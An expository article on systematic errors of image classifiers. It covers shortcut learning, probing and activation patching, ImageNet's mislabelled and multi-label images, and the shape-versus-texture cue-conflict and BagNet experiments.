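# Systematic errors of image classifiers and what they reveal about learned representations

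## How an image classifier works and what its errors can show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cow", "guitar" or "flatworm". For more than a decade, nearly all image classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, using labelled examples. Many of the networks' mistakes follow a pattern. A network may misclassify cows on a beach, or X-rays from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training data. Engineers care about such patterns because they can often repair a fault once they can describe it. The patterns are also evidence of what a network computes from an image on the way to its answer. This evidence is indirect, because a network can give the same wrong answer whether it lacks the right information or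 has it and doesn't use it.

### From pixels to a class

A digital colour image is a grid of points called pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A typical classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists how the numbers representing an image are arranged at successive stages of ResNet-50, a widely used network with about fifty layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. After the first few layers, the image has become a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers at each. The grid then gets coarser and holds more numbers at each position, first 14 by 14 with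 1,024 and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, and together they form its representation of the image. A feature is a quantity the network computes from the image. Researchers often treat it as a direction in the space of activations, so that the further the representation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

ResNet-50 then averages over the 49 positions, which leaves a list *h* of 2,048 numbers. The last step, the readout, is linear. For each class *c* the network has a list of weights *w_c* and a constant *b_c*, and the class score is *w_c · h + b_c*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

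ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its layers consist of small filters that slide across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge will do so anywhere in the image. Each sum covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, so opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer. The weights depend on the tokens' content. Many ViTs have an additional CLS token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the readout.

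CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021, differs from conventional image classifiers more in its training than in its layers. It has one network that turns images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text, and it is trained to give an image and its caption similar lists. To classify an image, the user writes each candidate class as a short text and picks the text whose list is closest to the image's. The user can therefore change the classes without retraining the model.

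Most of the experiments on these networks use ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014. "ImageNet" now usually means the 1,000 classes of the annual competition described in that paper, with about 1.2 million training images. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, online workers checked them, and each has exactly one label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose label is the highest-scoring class. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes, which makes some allowance for photographs with several objects.

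### Systematic and random errors

Accuracy measures how many images a classifier gets wrong, but not which ones. A systematic error recurs whenever an image has an identifiable property, while random errors can occur on any image in the test set. The table gives invented figures for two classifiers tested on the same 1,000 photographs of cows.

| Photographs of cows | Number | Errors of classifier A | Errors of classifier B |
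|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 900 | 72 (8%) | 18 (2%) |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 8 (8%) | 62 (62%) |
| All | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 80 (8%) |

Both classifiers have an error rate of 8%, but only B has a systematic error, which would make it useless on a farm by the sea. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) defines a weak subgroup, or slice, by comparing its error rate with the rate over the whole test set. The images in a slice must also share a property that a person could name, because otherwise anyone could collect the images a model got wrong and obtain a group with an error rate of 100%.

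*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) surveys published failures and distinguishes three common kinds of weak slice by their origin in the data. Some subgroups are rare in the training data, such as photographs taken at night. Others lack a second property that normally accompanies the class. Classifiers for collapsed lungs, for example, came to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they tended to miss patients without a drain. In the third kind, annotators made more mistakes than they did elsewhere.

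People look for slices by hand, going through the errors with heat maps that mark influential regions. Eyuboglu and colleagues consider this slow and prone to confirmation bias. Their automatic method, Domino, converts each image into its CLIP representation, searches for clusters of neighbouring images with many errors, and uses the text half of CLIP to describe each cluster in words. On 1,235 test cases with a known slice (some of them medical signals rather than images), it found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Failing to find a slice is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has no systematic errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues instead start with a list of properties that matter for safety, such as a pedestrian's age or how much of the body is hidden. CLIP tags each image with these properties, and an algorithm searches combinations of them for slices. The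 results are easy to read, but CLIP gets some tags wrong, and the search cannot find a property that isn't on the list.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Training makes many small corrections to the network's weights. For each labelled image, the procedure computes a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Because the loss depends only on that probability, the correction strengthens the weights that responded to any property of the image that raised the probability, whether that was the animal's outline or the grass under its hooves. The network can therefore learn to use any cue, meaning any property that can indicate the class, as long as it predicts the label.

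Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could solve the task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes around, because it had learned the locations.

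Location here was a spurious cue, meaning that it predicted the label in the training data but was not what the label means. The rule built on it was a shortcut. A shortcut works on the usual test set because that set is normally a random part of the same collection and has the same accidental links. In the table above, a rule that labels any picture with grass in it "cow" gets 900 of the 1,000 cows right. Exposing the rule requires a test set in which the link between grass and cows no longer holds.

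The cue a network learns to use depends on more than the data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut, and they name the loss function and the optimisation procedure as further influences. They doubt that larger datasets would solve the problem, since these would still show cows on grass. They use the same account to explain why many networks rely more on texture than on shape. They think it also partly explains adversarial examples, which are images with alterations too small for people to notice that change a network's output. As they acknowledge, the concept of a shortcut depends on somebody's intention, because only the person who set the task can say that shape was the right rule and location the wrong one. The concept also describes the rule a network uses to decide, not everything it computes.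 The network that sorted by location may have computed the shapes as well, and its errors alone cannot show whether it did.

### From a wrong answer to its source

If a classifier assigns another class to a beach photo labeled "cow", there are at least four possible explanations. The label may be wrong and the network right. The network may not have encoded the animal. It may have encoded the animal, but the readout ignores that information. Or another feature, such as the sand, may interfere.

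A little algebra separates the last three. Suppose that the final representation is *h = a u + b v*, where *u* is the direction for the animal, *v* the direction for sand, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly each is present. Leaving out the constant, the score for "cow" is

*w · h = a (w · u) + b (w · v)*.

If the animal was never encoded, *a* stays near zero whether or not there is a cow in the picture. If the animal is encoded but the readout doesn't use it, *a* is large but *w · u* is near zero, so the background determines the score. In the case of interference, the readout points along the animal's direction (*w = u*), but that direction overlaps with the background's direction, *v*. If *u* and *v* have length one, the score is *a + b (u · v)*. For *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and an overlap of −0.4, the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, because the sand's negative contribution outweighs the cow's positive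 one. Overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. A new readout on the same representation can fix the case where the old readout didn't use the animal. It can fix interference only if some direction still picks out the animal without the sand, and under superposition no set of readouts can do that for every feature at once. This analysis makes the simplifying assumption that features are directions that add up.

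The most direct way to test which cues a network uses is to alter one cue in the image and leave the rest alone. If the prediction changes when an experimenter puts grass under the same cow, the network uses the background. If the prediction stays the same when the cow is altered, the network does not use the cow, though it may still encode it. But an edit can also add a new cue. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of the squares. Across many ImageNet images, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to the content once a quarter of the image was black. A ViT did much better because the experimenters could delete the tokens for the unwanted patches instead of painting over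 them.

To find out what a network has encoded, researchers train a linear probe. They freeze the network, record its representations of many images, and train a new linear classifier on them to predict a property such as the class or the background. If the probe does well on new images, the property is decodable. Alain and Bengio attached probes for the ImageNet classes along the whole of ResNet-50, and the error fell from 0.99 at the pixels to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last. Part of this drop occurred because they averaged each channel over all positions, which gave the first probe only three numbers per image and the last 2,048. Probes can also recover properties that nobody trained the network to report. A linear classifier on the features of *DINOv3* (2025), a Meta model that learns from images without labels, identifies the species in 92.4% of the pictures in a standard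 bird dataset.

Probes can mislead whether they succeed or fail. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the objections, most of which come from work on language models. A probe may memorise its own training data, so some researchers train a second probe on random labels and count only the difference between the two scores. Even the random features of an untrained network let a probe do fairly well on some tasks, so a score means little without a baseline. The main objection is that the probe and the network's own readout are separate classifiers and may use different information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A failed probe also proves little. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) points out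 that the information may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate, and the ResNet-50 figures support this. No layer can add information about the image, so whatever the last probe recovered was already in the first block, where the probe failed.

The third test is to intervene on the activations. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on two images, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, combined this with probes in a ViT that they had trained to count black squares and rectangles. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the tokens of single objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but swapping a token could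 change the answer from "1" to "2". This is one small network tested on artificial pictures, and their explanation of the mismatch is tentative, but the result is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode, and that a probe can't necessarily decode the information a network uses.

Interventions have a weakness similar to that of edited images. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patched activations often fall outside the range that natural images produce. Suppose that all natural representations of a class lie within a circle of radius *r* centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Such activations may trigger pathways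 that are otherwise dormant, making the experiment seem to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Some departures are harmless because later layers do not react to them. The review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports disagreement about how often harmful departures occur in practice.

None of the three experiments can detect a wrong label, because they all assume the label is correct and test why the network's answer differed from it. Someone has to look at the photograph again to find a labeling mistake. Even then, there is not always a single right answer, since each image gets only one label from a thousand classes.

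## ImageNet images whose labels are wrong or incomplete

The people who labelled ImageNet judged only whether a photograph showed a particular class, which a search query had already fixed, rather than deciding for themselves what it showed. This procedure causes some of what researchers count as network error, and networks trained on the resulting labels have learned to imitate it.

### From search query to label

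*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet was labelled. ImageNet's makers took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They entered each class's synonyms into several search engines, sometimes with the parent class added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the queries in other languages. Each picture's proposed label was the class they had searched for. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then saw a description of that one class, links to Wikipedia and a grid of pictures. They were told to select every picture that contained an object of the class, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. A picture entered the dataset if a large enough majority of workers selected it.

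The workers who labeled ImageNet did not have to choose between classes or know what the other 999 were. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, show a photograph of an ox with a barn and a fence. It is labeled "ox" because a search for oxen found it, so a network that answers "barn" is marked wrong. Workers who don't see the alternatives can also accept an object that only resembles the class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Both labels seem reasonable on their own, but ImageNet has a better class for each object.

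Some ImageNet classes have no real boundary between them, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook". The Wikipedia links that workers received for laptops and notebooks overlapped. A picture's label in such a pair depends mostly on which query found it. Tsipras and colleagues found that, for some of these pairs, no network they examined could tell the two classes apart much better than chance.

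They also measured how the form of the question affects workers' answers. For 10,000 validation images, ten per class, they collected the original label and the top five predictions of each of ten networks, which gave about 14 candidate labels per image. One group of workers judged each candidate in isolation, as in the original procedure. On nearly 40% of the images, these workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original, and they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for what looked like one object. Another group saw the most popular candidates side by side and had to pick one label per object, which substantially reduced the number of accepted labels. According to this second group, 2,156 of the images contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was not the one the original label named.

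### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong have risen as people have checked more of the images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets, and 5.83% in ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is a lower bound because nobody checked the images the algorithm didn't flag. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the relative ranking of models.

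Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set of 50,000 images. They kept the original label wherever all their models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five workers assessed each image, seeing up to eight candidate labels at once, and a statistical model weighted their answers by each worker's estimated error rate. The resulting set, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They discarded the other 3,163 images, which ended up with no label. An answer counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any of an image's labels. The original labels score only 90.0%, and Noisy Student, one of the best networks of the time, scored 90.6%. Progress also looked slower under ReaL. Each additional point of ordinary accuracy corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

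The most thorough check so far is Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators examined all 50,000 images, looking at the contents of each class before defining it, and drew boxes around the objects. They found that 6,036 of the original labels, about 12%, were wrong. Of the mislabelled images, 2,763 show a single ImageNet class other than the labelled one, 1,387 show several classes but not the labelled one, and 1,886 show no ImageNet class. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an almost identical snake, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

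In this study, a third of the images have more than one valid label, compared with 14.9% in ReaL. Much of the gap depends on how closely the annotators looked, so the share of multi-label images has no single correct value. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. After finding that people were zooming in on socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels across, they changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight.

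### Mistakes that survive a second look

Correcting the labels removes many apparent errors, but not all. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined the mistakes of ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They used 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had recorded multiple valid labels. A panel of five researchers reviewed all 676 mistakes the network made by those labels, discussing disagreements and searching the web for evidence. In one case they identified a city from a bridge in the background and looked up pictures of its taxis, which showed that the network had been right to call a yellow car a taxi. The panel removed 298 of the 676 mistakes because the network's answer was right or debatable or the label was faulty. That left 378 mistakes and raised the network's accuracy from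 96.3% to 97.9%.

They sorted these 378 into four categories:

| Category | What the photograph shows | Network's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: confusion of two similar classes | a wall clock | sundial | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary: the object resembles the answer but has no ImageNet class | a chinchilla, in an image with the label "syringe" | hamster | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an object that isn't there | a desk with a mouse and monitor, but no computer | desktop computer | 13.8% |
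| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | an untypical stove | hamper | 7.9% |

The panel also rated 155 of the mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. Calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle was a major mistake, while confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, both large white dogs, was a minor one. The panel admits that these ratings are partly subjective, and its members were not experts on animals. But no reasonable labelling would call dough a jigsaw puzzle, so label noise cannot explain all of the mistakes.

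Some of the spurious correlations can be traced to the training data. When the network wrongly predicted "dishwasher", the panel retrieved the ten training images with the most similar representations. Eight showed cluttered dishes but no dishwasher. In another case, the network classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. All ten of the nearest training images showed shovels standing upright outdoors. These images suggest where the network learned these correlations, but nobody retrained it without them to check.

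A panel cannot repeat this work for every new network, so Peychev and colleagues automated it and applied it to 962 models. Their program first sets aside apparent errors that are really faults in the labels. These are either overlapping classes, as when a network answers "tusker" for an African elephant, or missing labels, as with the ox and the barn. The program then looks for fine-grained errors, such as mistaking a French horn for a cornet, using 161 hand-made groups of classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse.

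To identify out-of-vocabulary errors, the program retrieves the ten most similar training images and checks whether any belongs to the same group as the network's answer. If one does, a second classifier chooses among a wider set of WordNet names, and if the name it picks is not an ImageNet class, the error counts as out-of-vocabulary. For non-prototypical objects, the program uses the panel's annotations, and for spurious correlations, it checks how often the predicted class appears together with the true one. The program labels the remaining errors unexplained model failures.

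Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Fine-grained confusions explained up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things and up to 50% on artefacts, where spurious correlations were more common. The share of unexplained failures fell quickly as accuracy rose and, at equal accuracy, was lower for models with more training data. Vasudevan and colleagues, by contrast, saw no significant change in error severity between ViT-3B and a slightly better model, Greedy Soups. The two results are compatible, since comparing two strong models could easily miss a trend that shows up across hundreds of weak and strong ones. The program assigns any ambiguous error to the mildest category that fits, so it undercounts severe failures.

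### Networks that predict the labeller's choice

If a photograph shows a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all four labels are valid, but ImageNet records only one. If that label were chosen at random from the valid ones, a classifier that recognised everything in image *i* could do no better than guess, and would match the recorded label with probability 1/|*L_i*|, where *L_i* is the image's set of valid labels. Beyer and colleagues averaged this probability over the images in the class "desktop computer" and got 29.9%. Noisy Student matched the recorded label on 71.1% of them.

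This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because a network that always answered "desktop computer" for such scenes would score 100% on that class but do badly on "monitor" and "desk". Beyer and colleagues found stronger evidence in all 253 classes for which random guessing would score below 90%, excluding hard-to-distinguish animals. When they sorted each model's accuracies on these classes from lowest to highest, the best networks were above random guessing along the whole curve. Favouring some classes over others could not produce this result, so the networks must have picked up clues to which label ImageNet had chosen.

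Tsipras and colleagues examined 650 images where most workers picked a different main object from the one in the label. The networks still matched the label much more often than a random choice among the objects would have, so a learned tendency to name the main object does not fully explain why they match the labels. For example, many pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, also show a military uniform, which people consider the main object, but the networks still predict "pickelhaube". A likely reason is that searches for the helmet often return pictures that include uniforms, while searches for uniforms rarely return pictures that include the helmet.

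Classifiers also reproduce labels that are simply wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and compared each model's answers with the old and new labels. Of these images, 2,972 contain at least one ImageNet class but not the one in the original label. EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, matches the old labels on 90.13% of all the images, the new labels on 90.04%, and both on only 84.37%. It therefore matches only the old label on 5.76% of the images, or about 1,800. All of these must be among the 2,972, so EVA-02 gave the wrong original label on roughly 61% of them. The same calculation for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that answers in text, gives about 38%. Some of the old labels may have been defensible, which would raise both figures, so the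 gap between the models is more informative than either figure.

A network can reproduce a wrong label on a photograph it has never seen only if similar photographs in the training set carry the same wrong label. Random label errors would not teach it this, so the wrong labels must be systematic too. The network could also learn wrong labels from near-duplicates, since Vasudevan and colleagues found training pictures from the same photo shoots as validation pictures. They also found 797 validation images that appear pixel for pixel in the training set under a different label. A ResNet-50 trained on the full set matched the validation label on 26.9% of these images, compared with 40.2% for one trained without the duplicates. The first network had evidently memorised some individual labels as well as learning general patterns.

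In these cases the networks seem to detect the other objects too. Beyer and colleagues found that the networks' second and third guesses were also valid labels far more often than chance, although less often than the first. The representation of the desk scene thus contains evidence for several correct answers and cues about which one the dataset would record, and training has rewarded the readout for using those cues. Both studies examined only the networks' answers, so they do not show what the cues are. The cues might be the framing of the picture or the combination of objects.

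### Do corrected labels favour models?

Most of these relabelling studies take their candidate labels from model predictions. If people can only accept or reject those candidates, they can't add an object that every model missed, and a later model that correctly predicts it is marked wrong. If all the models repeat an error in the original label, people may never review the image. Reviewing only apparent mistakes also biases the measured accuracy, because predictions that match a wrong label still count as correct.

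Beyer and colleagues gathered candidate labels from 19 models with different designs and training data, and always included the original label. To reduce the workload, they selected six of the models, whose proposals covered 97.1% of the labels that five experts had accepted on 256 test images. The experts had themselves worked from the 19 models' proposals, so this figure is weaker evidence of full coverage than it appears. Tsipras and colleagues took candidates from both weak and strong networks. Vasudevan and colleagues set aside 68 major mistakes as a small test set, ImageNet-M, and searched these images by hand for valid labels that no model had predicted.

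Volkov and colleagues went furthest by having annotators look at every image and letting them use any of the 1,000 classes. Model suggestions were anonymous and optional, but the researchers acknowledge that they may still have influenced people. An experiment by Kisel and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Annotators reviewed the 2,972 disputed images again, this time with GPT-4o's answer among four anonymous candidates in random order. GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% under the earlier labels to 55% under the revised ones. The experiment cannot show whether the annotators corrected their own oversights or were swayed by GPT-4o's answers.

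### How much genuine error remains

Volkov and colleagues scored recent models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. The last two columns cover only images with a single valid class.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Old label right | Old label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP2-g, trained on images and captions | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
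| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |

The order of the models reverses in the last column, where reproducing ImageNet's labelling patterns no longer raises a model's score. GPT-5.4 might have been helped by the annotators seeing model suggestions while relabelling. But Kisel and colleagues had already found the same tendency with their first-pass labels, made before the annotators saw GPT-4o's answers. Models trained on ImageNet's labels gained least from the corrections and did worst on images whose old label was wrong.

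By the new labels, the best classifier in the table still gets 8.6% of the images wrong. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues found an error rate of only 1.4% for Greedy Soups, after experts had reviewed its mistakes one by one and dropped the debatable ones. On a subset of 1,000 images, Greedy Soups was also more accurate than the best human labeller (98.6% against 97.4%), though the human was slightly better on objects (99.0% against 98.8%). The true error rate of the best ImageNet classifiers probably lies between 1.4% and 8.6%. Experts who reviewed EVA-02's mistakes in the same way would presumably drop some of them, especially among animals, where Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not experts.

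GPT-5.4's error rate of 22% is harder to interpret because the model answered in free text, which a program then matched to the nearest of the 1,000 class names. When Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full list to choose from instead, its accuracy on the old labels rose from 70.9% to 76.4%, so the test format accounts for some of the apparent error.

Label errors are far more common in collections of images that models get wrong. ImageNet-Hard collects images from several ImageNet-like datasets that no model in a group classified correctly under any crop tried. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked 5,464 of its ImageNet images against Volkov and colleagues' annotations and found that 32% had no correct label, so any correct answer for those images would count as an error.

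## A cat with elephant skin: the experiment on shape and texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the network used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) separated the two with cue conflicts, which are pictures whose outline and texture come from different classes. One picture has the outline of a tabby cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its next two guesses were indri, a kind of lemur, and black swan. People shown such pictures usually classified them by outline.

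### The shape hypothesis

The experiment tested what Geirhos and colleagues call the shape hypothesis, the idea that a convolutional network detects edges in its early layers, combines them into parts such as wheels and car windows, and recognises a car once enough of the parts are in place. Visualisations of late layers gave this idea some support, because they often showed object parts. So did the fact that convolutional networks were the best available models of the brain areas people use to recognise objects, since people rely mainly on shape. However, networks could still classify pictures after an algorithm had scrambled the overall shape, and they did poorly on sketches, which keep the shape but have no texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed the texture hypothesis, that these networks rely more on texture than on global shape.

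In the experiment, shape meant all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. Texture meant a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, like fur. Manufactured objects rarely have a distinctive surface, so for their textures the experiment used pictures of many copies side by side, such as a wall of bottles.

### How the experiment worked

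Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories of animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and household objects (chair, clock, knife, bottle, oven and keyboard). For each category they collected ten pictures of an object on a white background and three pictures of a texture. They replaced any picture that one of their four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) got wrong, so every network could recognise both of the pictures combined in each test image.

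The first experiments removed cues from the pictures. Removing colour made little difference, but filling the outlines with black or reducing the pictures to line drawings lowered the networks' accuracy much more than people's. This result is ambiguous, because a network trained on photographs may fail on line drawings merely because it was not trained on any.

The cue-conflict images avoid part of this problem because they look more like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made them with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category when they analyzed the results.

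In the main experiment, ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, since these networks pass signals only forwards. The experimenters kept the instructions neutral, telling participants to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. They used the WordNet hierarchy to map the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

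If *S* is the number of answers that match the shape and *T* the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet's was 42.9%, GoogLeNet's 31.2%, ResNet-50's 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%.

The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, which were common because a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 trained for the study answered with the shape on 11.7% of the images and with the texture on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The network named a third category on the remaining 40% of the images.

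The human score of 95.9% may reflect what people could make out in the images as well as what they preferred. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, but these people still mostly chose shapes. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this group had named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%, so people evidently had trouble recognising the textures at all. AlexNet's shape bias depended on the software. It was 25.3% in another implementation instead of 42.9%, while ResNet-50's stayed at 22.1%. Later researchers have raised further objections to the images and measured the preference in other ways, but the gap between people and these four networks on this test is large.

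### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

One possible reason for the preference is that ImageNet doesn't require anything else. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far a network can get without any global shape. Their BagNets are modified ResNet-50s. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the filters that cover 3 by 3 positions with filters that cover only one, so that the 2,048 numbers at each position of the last layer depend on a patch of just 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. If *h_p* is the list of numbers for patch *p*, *w_c* holds the weights for class *c*, and there are *N* patches, the class score is

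*s_c* = (1/*N*) Σ_p *w_c · h_p*.

An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages over positions before its readout, but by then the features at each position can depend on most of the image. In a BagNet, each patch adds evidence independently, regardless of its position, so five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches it managed 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Because a BagNet adds up the evidence from each patch, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches had decided an answer. Fingers in front of a greenish background were often the evidence for "tench", a large fish, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer,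 and a photograph of a cleaver was classified as "Granny Smith" because of the edge of a green cucumber.

Many of these small patches are not textures in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because they contain local shapes such as a finger, an eye or a flamingo's beak. BagNets therefore show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of the parts, which is a somewhat different claim from the texture hypothesis.

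The BagNet results also show only that small patches are sufficient for classifying images, and an ordinary network might still use more. There is good evidence that VGG-16 uses little more. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps the local patterns and destroys the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images very difficult. They also covered patches of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by covering each patch separately adds up exactly to the evidence lost by covering them all. In VGG-16, the two amounts nearly matched for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. They matched less closely in deeper networks such as ResNet-50, so these networks combine distant parts of the image to some extent.

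### Taking the texture out of the training data

If networks prefer texture because it predicts the labels, training them on images where it doesn't should change that preference. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the surface patterns of every ImageNet image with those of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The contours mostly survived, but one cat might have the brushwork of a seascape and the next that of a portrait. The table gives top-5 accuracies for a ResNet-50 and three BagNets.

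| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

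The BagNets' losses in the third column confirm that the new dataset removes most of the local evidence. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches drops from 70.0% to 10.0% accuracy, while the full ResNet-50 still reaches 79.0%. The features ResNet-50 learned from stylised images also worked on photographs, where the contours are still present, but those it learned from photographs were nearly useless on stylised images.

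Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ordinary ImageNet raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The layers and training procedure were the same, so the difference came from the data. In ordinary ImageNet, a weight that responds to fur lowers the loss on many cat images, so training strengthens it. In Stylized-ImageNet, the same weight lowers the loss on some images and raises it on others, so its updates tend to cancel, while updates to weights that respond to contours still accumulate. Geirhos and colleagues also used different style-transfer algorithms for the training and test images, which makes it less likely that the network had only adapted to the artefacts of one method.

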